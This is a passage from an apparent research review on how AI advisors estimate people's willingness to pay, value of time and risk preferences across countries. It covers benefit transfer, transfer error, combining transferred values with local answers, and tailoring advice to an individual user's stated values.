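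A model's multiple-choice answers can also resemble people's answers when its written advice doesn't. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) gave models scenarios in which a government restricts a right, for instance during a natural disaster. They compared the models with four human raters on 20 of the scenarios. No model differed significantly from the raters when choosing a number from 1 to 5, but nine of eleven did when writing a paragraph, and most of those nine endorsed restrictions more than the raters had. Four raters are too few to represent any population, but the contrast illustrates how a consistent measure may still not measure what researchers claim, a point from psychometrics that *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) applies to language models. Developers who care about the advice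 a model gives should therefore test that advice directly, as Agarwal and colleagues did with their dilemmas.

#### The risk of stereotypes

Even an accurate national average can mislead an advisor about the person asking. Agarwal and colleagues accept that a model risks stereotyping users if it defaults to the statistical centre of their country, but reply that ignoring national tendencies erases real differences. Their data preserves disagreement within each country, since every comparison starts from one person's answers, but training may still lose that disagreement. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) describes earlier work in which training on World Values Survey data made a model treat different cultures more alike and damaged its factual knowledge.

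Developers can also adjust a model to the individual user instead of the country. In the hotel experiment from *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, described in the first section, examples of a user's expensive past choices raised the model's willingness to pay for better rooms, and examples of cheap ones lowered it. Past choices give some information about both taste and budget, so they can correct errors that a country label would introduce.

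### Prices for time and risk in different countries

Value surveys contain no prices, so they can't show how much money a model would trade for something on a user's behalf. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring this across the world. The researchers told five models to act as an assistant to a user who had just arrived at an appointment and could be paid to wait an hour. They varied the user's country across all 193 UN member states and the payment from $1 to $25. For each country, they estimated the payment at which a model switched from refusing to accepting.

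| Model | Average for Africa | Average for Europe | Variation between countries explained by income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $13.10 | $20.70 | 26% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $2.30 | $6.60 | 82% |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.10 | $6.30 | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $4.60 | $8.80 | 39% |
| Mistral Large 3 | $16.50 | $18.50 | 24% |

All five models set the highest amounts for Europeans, and the amounts from DeepSeek and GLM closely followed national incomes. The real adjustment may be steeper than the table shows, because He and colleagues recorded any value below $1 as $1 and any value above $25 as $25. National measures of patience explained less than 30 per cent of the variation in every model, so DeepSeek and GLM seem to have adjusted mostly for income, not attitudes to waiting.

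A model's amounts could track income perfectly and still be ten times too high everywhere, so a close fit with income doesn't show that the amounts are right. Transport economists, whom He and colleagues cite, often value an hour of travel time at about a quarter of after-tax pay, or about half in low- and middle-income countries. By that rule, someone earning $20 an hour would want $5 for an hour, and someone earning $2 in a poorer country would want $1 (the wages are invented, and waiting isn't the same as travelling). DeepSeek's and GLM's averages are roughly this size. An assistant using Claude Haiku's average for Africa would turn down $10 on behalf of someone who would have waited for $1.

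The results also depended on the prompt's wording. Mistral's average demands by continent were between $9 and $18 with two versions of the prompt, but a third version with the same meaning produced a demand of $25 for all 193 countries. With that version, Claude Haiku's demand was also $25 for most countries. DeepSeek's and GLM's results varied much less with the wording.

In the travel experiment in *Valuing Time in Silicon*, which used American incomes, GPT-4o valued an hour at $6.74 for someone earning $15 an hour and $8.77 for someone earning $50. This is an income elasticity of only about 0.2. If the same elasticity applied between countries, the value of time for a person with a twentieth of the income would be only about half as high.

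#### A comparison with people in four cities

None of these experiments compares a model's prices with those of people in several countries. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, made such a comparison for risk. They used existing surveys in Sydney, Hong Kong, Dhaka and Nanjing, in which people chose between lotteries. They told two OpenAI models each respondent's city, age, gender, education and income, and had them choose as that person would. From the choices they estimated r, the degree of risk aversion, in the utility function:

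U(x) = x^(1−r) / (1−r)

Someone with r = 0 cares only about the average payout, and a higher r means more caution. The last column below, which is not from the study, uses the simplest form of benefit transfer and predicts each city's r from the average of the other three.

| City | People | GPT-4o | o1-mini | Average of the other cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.42 | 1.39 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
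| Hong Kong | 0.77 | 1.62 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| Dhaka | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Nanjing | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Average error | | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

GPT-4o was too cautious everywhere. One lottery in the Sydney survey gave an even chance of winning 20 or 0.50. By the formula, this lottery was worth a guaranteed 7.33 to the average respondent but only 1.72 to GPT-4o's imitation of them. An advisor with those preferences would tell people to sell the lottery for less than a quarter of what it was worth to them. The newer o1-mini did much better, but it was no more accurate than averaging the results from the other three cities, even though it had each respondent's personal details.

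This is weak evidence about current models, since both date from 2024. The lotteries also differed between cities, and the Dhaka sample was mostly taxi drivers, so some of the differences between populations may come from how the surveys were done.

Song and colleagues also translated the prompts into Chinese for Hong Kong and Nanjing, and the error grew for both models in both cities. In Nanjing, GPT-4o's r rose from 0.36 to 0.95, compared with 0.13 for the real respondents. Language had an even larger effect in *Cash or Comfort?* (2025), which measured how much money models would accept for a user's inconvenience. Switching from English to another language nearly always raised the amount, sometimes by as much as a hundredfold. The increases did not clearly follow the cost of living where people speak the language.

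## When a transferred value is good enough to give advice

A transferred value can be quite inaccurate and still lead to good advice, because an error matters only if it changes the recommendation. In the earlier example, a $30 motorcycle helmet is worth $42.50 to the buyer in the poorer country if the income elasticity is 1. If that estimate is off by up to 40 per cent in either direction, about the typical transfer error, the true value could be anywhere from $25.50 to $59.50. The price lies inside that range, so the error could change the advice. If the helmet cost $5, it would be worth buying at any value in the range.

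Economists usually express transfer error as a share of the local value, which gives a slightly different threshold. The advice to buy is wrong if the local value is below the price, so the largest overestimate that the advice can withstand is:

Tolerable overestimate = transferred value / price − 1

This is 42 per cent at $30, 6 per cent at $40 and 750 per cent at $5. Even the lower bound on the helmet's value from economic theory, $5.79, is above $5.

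British government analysts call a breakeven point, such as the breakeven VSL for the helmet, a switching value. In an example from HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), a project has benefits of £3.54 million and costs of £2.96 million, of which £2 million is the initial investment. That investment could rise by 29 per cent, to £2.58 million, before the project stopped being worthwhile. If analysts had transferred the benefit estimate from another population, an overestimate of 20 per cent, half the typical transfer error, would be enough to make a bad investment look worthwhile.

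### What a wrong recommendation costs

Wrong advice does little harm when the true value is close to the threshold at which the advice would change. If someone pays $30 for a helmet that is worth $28 to them, they lose $2.

To estimate the average loss, suppose that transfer errors follow a bell curve on a log scale, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Half of all transferred values would then be within a factor of 1.4 of the local value, which roughly matches the typical error. The helmet would have a 24 per cent chance of being worth less than $30 locally. The average loss would be $1.72 per buyer, counting the loss as zero whenever the advice is right.

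That is also the most it would be worth paying, per buyer, to learn the exact local value. A survey would be worth up to $1.7 million if it served a million buyers, but it would not be worth running for just one. For the $5 helmet, the amount per buyer is practically zero.

These numbers are probably too low. In the review by Kaul and colleagues, about one transfer in seven was more than 2.7 times the local value, while the bell curve implies about one in 44. The twentyfold income gap also makes this transfer harder than most. If the standard deviation were 1 instead of 0.5, the chance of wrong advice would be 36 per cent and the average loss would be $4.69.

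### How much accuracy a decision needs

David Brookshire, who co-wrote the 1992 introduction to benefit transfer, ranked decisions by the accuracy they require. As the OECD describes it, his scale runs from learning roughly what something is worth, to a first screening of policy options, to an actual policy decision, to a court case over compensation for environmental damage, which requires the most accuracy. For the last two, the OECD suggests that analysts need either compelling evidence that the transfer is valid or a new local study.

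In one conversation, an AI advisor might explain what is at stake in a choice, narrow down the options, recommend a purchase and then discuss an operation that the user can't reverse. A transferred value that is good enough for explaining the choice may not be good enough for discussing the operation.

The scale has no percentages attached, and economists have not agreed on any. Ready and colleagues considered their average error of 38 per cent probably acceptable, given the other uncertainties in a policy analysis, some of which can be far larger. The OECD describes a dispute over taking water from the River Kennet in England, where a review changed the number of households assumed to care about the river by a factor of 75, which mattered far more than a 40 per cent error in the value per household would have.

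There is also no agreed rule for when to pay for a local study. Research on the value of information suggests that new studies are often worth their cost for environmental decisions, but that a transfer still leads to better decisions than having no value. Accepting only very similar source studies can also make the estimate worse, because it may leave so few that one odd result dominates.

Another approach is to publish each value with a rating of its reliability. The Global Safety Value Bank (Lloyd's Register Foundation, 2026) gives each value one red, amber or green rating for the quality of the evidence and another for how well the value is likely to transfer outside the United Kingdom. The Foundation describes the second rating as subjective. An advisor could use such ratings to decide when to warn the user or ask for more information.

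### Testing whether two values are close enough

Small, imprecise surveys often pass the usual test of equality, so some economists prefer equivalence tests. The analyst chooses a tolerance in advance, calculates a 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the two values, and checks that the whole interval lies within the tolerance.

Suppose that a transferred value is 10 per cent higher than the local estimate. The result of each test depends on how precise the comparison is:

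| Standard error of the difference | Usual test of equality | Smallest tolerance at which the transfer passes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | Rejects the transfer | 17% |
| 12 points | Does not reject it | 30% |
| 30 points | Does not reject it | 59% |

The usual test rejects the transfer only in the first row, where the evidence is strongest that the two values are close. It accepts the transfer in the last row, where the true gap could be nearly 60 per cent.

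The last column is the minimum tolerance level, one of the measures on which scaling by income did best around the Baltic Sea. Ahtiainen and colleagues therefore argue that scaling by income should become the standard for quick transfers and the baseline for judging more complicated ones.

The acceptable error in a transferred value should depend on the decision. A transfer that passes a test allowing 30 per cent error is accurate enough for advice on the $30 helmet, where the advice would still be right if the value were overestimated by 42 per cent, but not for advice on a $40 helmet.

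### Combining a transferred value with local answers

A developer who can't afford a full local survey could still ask a few local people and combine their answers with the transferred value. The standard method gives more weight to whichever source is more precise. On a log scale, let the transfer error have a standard deviation of 0.5, as before, and let individuals in the target population differ from one another with a standard deviation of 1. Both figures are illustrative. The transferred value then has a variance of 0.5², or 0.25, and the average of n local answers has a variance of 1/n. The weight on the local answers is:

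Weight = 0.25 / (0.25 + 1/n)

Suppose that the transferred value is $42.50 and the local answers average $20 on the log scale:

| Local answers | Weight on them | Combined value | Half of errors are within a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | $42.50 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 20% | $36.55 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 50% | $29.15 | 1.27 |
| 36 | 90% | $21.57 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 96% | $20.59 | 1.07 |

Together, four local answers count as much as the transferred value, and in this example they are enough to change the advice on the $30 helmet. If the transfer error had a standard deviation of 1, one answer would count as much. Local answers are therefore most useful where incomes differ most, which is where researchers have collected the fewest.

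The formula assumes that the respondents are a random sample. Suppose a developer recruits them online in the capital, and people there would pay 1.5 times as much as people in the rest of the country. Collecting more answers then only makes the wrong figure more precise. PRISM has a similar weakness, since its participants were all online workers fluent in English. A developer can allow for this by adding a term for the likely size of the bias, b:

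Weight = 0.25 / (0.25 + b² + 1/n)

With b = 0.4, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.5, the weight on local answers never exceeds 61 per cent, however many people respond. The developer has to guess b, though, because it can't be estimated from the answers alone.

Badly designed questions are harder to correct for, because combining the transferred value with local answers leaves any bias that they share in place.

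### From a population to one person

Even a perfect national figure can be far from the value that the person asking holds. With a standard deviation of 1 between individuals, half differ from the median by more than a factor of about two. If the median value for the helmet is $42.50, a quarter of people value it at less than $22 and another quarter at more than $83.

National figures are also usually averages in dollars, which a few people with very high values pull up. With this much variation, the average is 1.65 times the median. If the average is $42.50, the median is about $26, and only 44 per cent of people should buy the helmet at $30. A regulator can reasonably use the average, because it weighs gains to some people against losses to others, but an advisor that used it would recommend the helmet to everyone and be wrong for 56 per cent of them.

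The best international data also show that most variation lies within countries. The Global Preference Survey, part of the 2012 Gallup World Poll, covered about 80,000 people in 76 countries. It measured patience, willingness to take risks, altruism, trust, and how readily people return favours or punish unfairness. Differences between countries accounted for 13.5 per cent of the variation in patience, 9 per cent in risk-taking and 7 to 12.3 per cent in the other traits. Knowing someone's country would narrow the range of likely values for their patience by only 7 per cent, since √(1 − 0.135) is 0.93.

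Still, average patience differed significantly in 83 per cent of all pairs of countries. Some of the variation within countries is also noise in people's answers. Under a very cautious assumption about this noise, differences between countries could account for three times as much of the variation, or about 40 per cent for patience.

We can also learn little from the survey about differences in dollar values, because interviewers scaled the sums of money in their questions to each country's median household income. This removed much of the effect of income, and WTP in dollars would differ more between countries than the scaled values do. So a country label may be more useful for estimating a user's budget than for guessing their tastes.

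It may become less useful for tastes over time. In *Have Preferences Become More Similar Worldwide?*, Kotschy and Sunde (2023) analysed the same survey and found that preferences differ less between countries among people born more recently.

### Asking the user

A regulator has to set one pollution limit for everyone who lives along a river, but an advisor talks to one person at a time and can ask what they want.

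The same illustrative figures suggest how much this could help. Suppose the user answers one question about what the helmet is worth to them, and the answer differs from what they would decide after careful thought. The table shows two possible standard deviations for that difference, again on a log scale.

| What the advisor knows | Half of errors are within a factor of |
|---|---|
| The transferred national value | 2.13 |
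| The exact national value | 1.96 |
| The transferred value and one rough answer from the user (standard deviation 1) | 1.65 |
| The transferred value and one fairly reliable answer (standard deviation 0.5) | 1.36 |

Under these assumptions, even a rough answer from the user is worth more than a flawless national survey.

*Measuring Economic Preferences with Behavioral Experiments and Surveys Across the Globe* (Kosfeld, Sharafi and colleagues, 2026) compared survey answers, including answers to questions from the Global Preference Survey, with choices made for real money by 1,932 students in China, Colombia, Iran, Kenya and the United States. Hypothetical versions of the real choices predicted behaviour best in every country. Self-ratings, such as how willing someone is to take risks in general, predicted it less well and seemed to measure a different aspect of the same preference. Several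 of the survey measures performed relatively poorly in Kenya. An advisor would probably learn more by asking people to choose between specific options, such as a helmet or $30, than by asking whether they are cautious.

A few such questions can be enough. To measure attitudes to risk, the Global Preference Survey offered people a choice between a sure payment and an even chance of a larger prize. The next question raised the sure payment for anyone who chose the gamble and lowered it for anyone who didn't. Five answers can distinguish 2⁵, or 32, levels of risk tolerance. An advisor could vary the price of a helmet in the same way.

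### How well models use stated values

Asking helps only if the model uses the answers. Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *EVALUESTEER* with six models, including general language models and trained reward models. They built 288 user profiles from World Values Survey answers and preferences about writing style. A full profile had about 200 statements about the person's values, such as whether religion was important to them, and four about style. Each model received a profile, a request and two responses, and had to choose the response that suited the person.

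With the full profile, even the best model was right less than 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With only the relevant statements, the best models were right more than 99 per cent of the time. The second figure is high partly because the researchers kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 had chosen correctly from the relevant statements. Still, the drop with the full profile shows that the models often failed to find or apply the relevant statements among 200.

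The models also gave style too much weight. When one answer matched the person's values and the other matched their preferred style, the models chose the style match more often, by an average of 33 percentage points. They still favored style when the researchers cut the profile to four statements about values and four about style. A user who likes short, friendly answers could therefore get short, friendly advice that follows someone else's priorities.

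A newer test, *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026), used the values of real people. It used 152 very different profiles, selected from 959 Americans who had completed a 57-item questionnaire on 19 values, such as security, achievement and caring for others. Llama 3.1 8B then gave each person advice on dilemmas in which values conflicted.

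To choose which values to mention in the prompt, the researchers multiplied each value's importance to the person by its relevance to the dilemma (0, 0.5 or 1) and took the top two. They also listed up to two relevant values that mattered little to the person. An AI rater scored how strongly the advice expressed each value, and the researchers correlated these scores with the person's priorities. A correlation of 1 means the scores and priorities put the values in the same order, and 0 means no relationship.

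| What the model received | Correlation with the person's values |
|---|---|
| No information about the person | 0.131 |
| Age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation | 0.133 |
| The full value profile | 0.292 |
| Only the selected values | 0.372 |
| The selected values, with extra training to express them | 0.522 |

Demographic details added almost nothing, which is a reason for caution about any advisor that adjusts its advice to a user's characteristics. As in *EVALUESTEER*, a few relevant facts worked better than a full profile. The ranking was the same with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, though the researchers did not try the extra training on that model.

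The improvement was less obvious to human readers. They rated how strongly the advice reflected the selected values at 4.44 out of 6 for the original advice and 4.62 when the prompt included those values. The extra training also made the reasoning somewhat worse, lowering the readers' rating from 4.04 to 3.88 out of 5. Advice matched people's values least well when they put power, achievement or wealth first, perhaps because models tend to favour caution and concern for others.

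Neither test included prices or measured whether people made better decisions. Both used models much weaker than today's best, which may be better at picking out the relevant facts. Still, the tests suggest that an advisor should ask about the trade-off at hand instead of collecting a long profile in advance.

### The costs of asking

People may not have a ready answer when an advisor asks what they value. Someone who asks whether to buy a helmet has probably never considered what a 1 in 10,000 reduction in the risk of death is worth to them, and asking for a figure leaves them with the problem they wanted help with. They may make up a figure, which might have been different if the question had been worded differently. Kosfeld and colleagues list other known problems with survey answers, including inattention, self-serving answers and people comparing themselves with different reference groups.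 Ghate and colleagues add that preferences depend on context and sometimes contradict the values people state. An advisor can reduce these problems by first explaining the risk and describing what else the money could buy.

Collecting people's values also puts their privacy at risk. Poole and Jahanbakhsh regard value profiles as sensitive personal data and argue that a system should collect them only with informed consent that people can withdraw. Ghate and colleagues would also let users inspect and delete their profiles. Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that advice matched to someone's values is likely to be more persuasive, so a company could use the same profile to sell that person things they don't need. They see no technical fix and recommend telling users when an answer has been tailored to their values. An advisor that asks one question about one purchase and doesn't store the answer creates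 much less risk.

Questions also take time, and some decisions don't justify asking them. With the illustrative figures for transfer error and differences between individuals, there is a 38 per cent chance that the $30 helmet is worth less than its price to a particular user, so a question or two could easily change the advice. The chance is 3 per cent for the $5 helmet, so the advisor can reasonably recommend it without asking.
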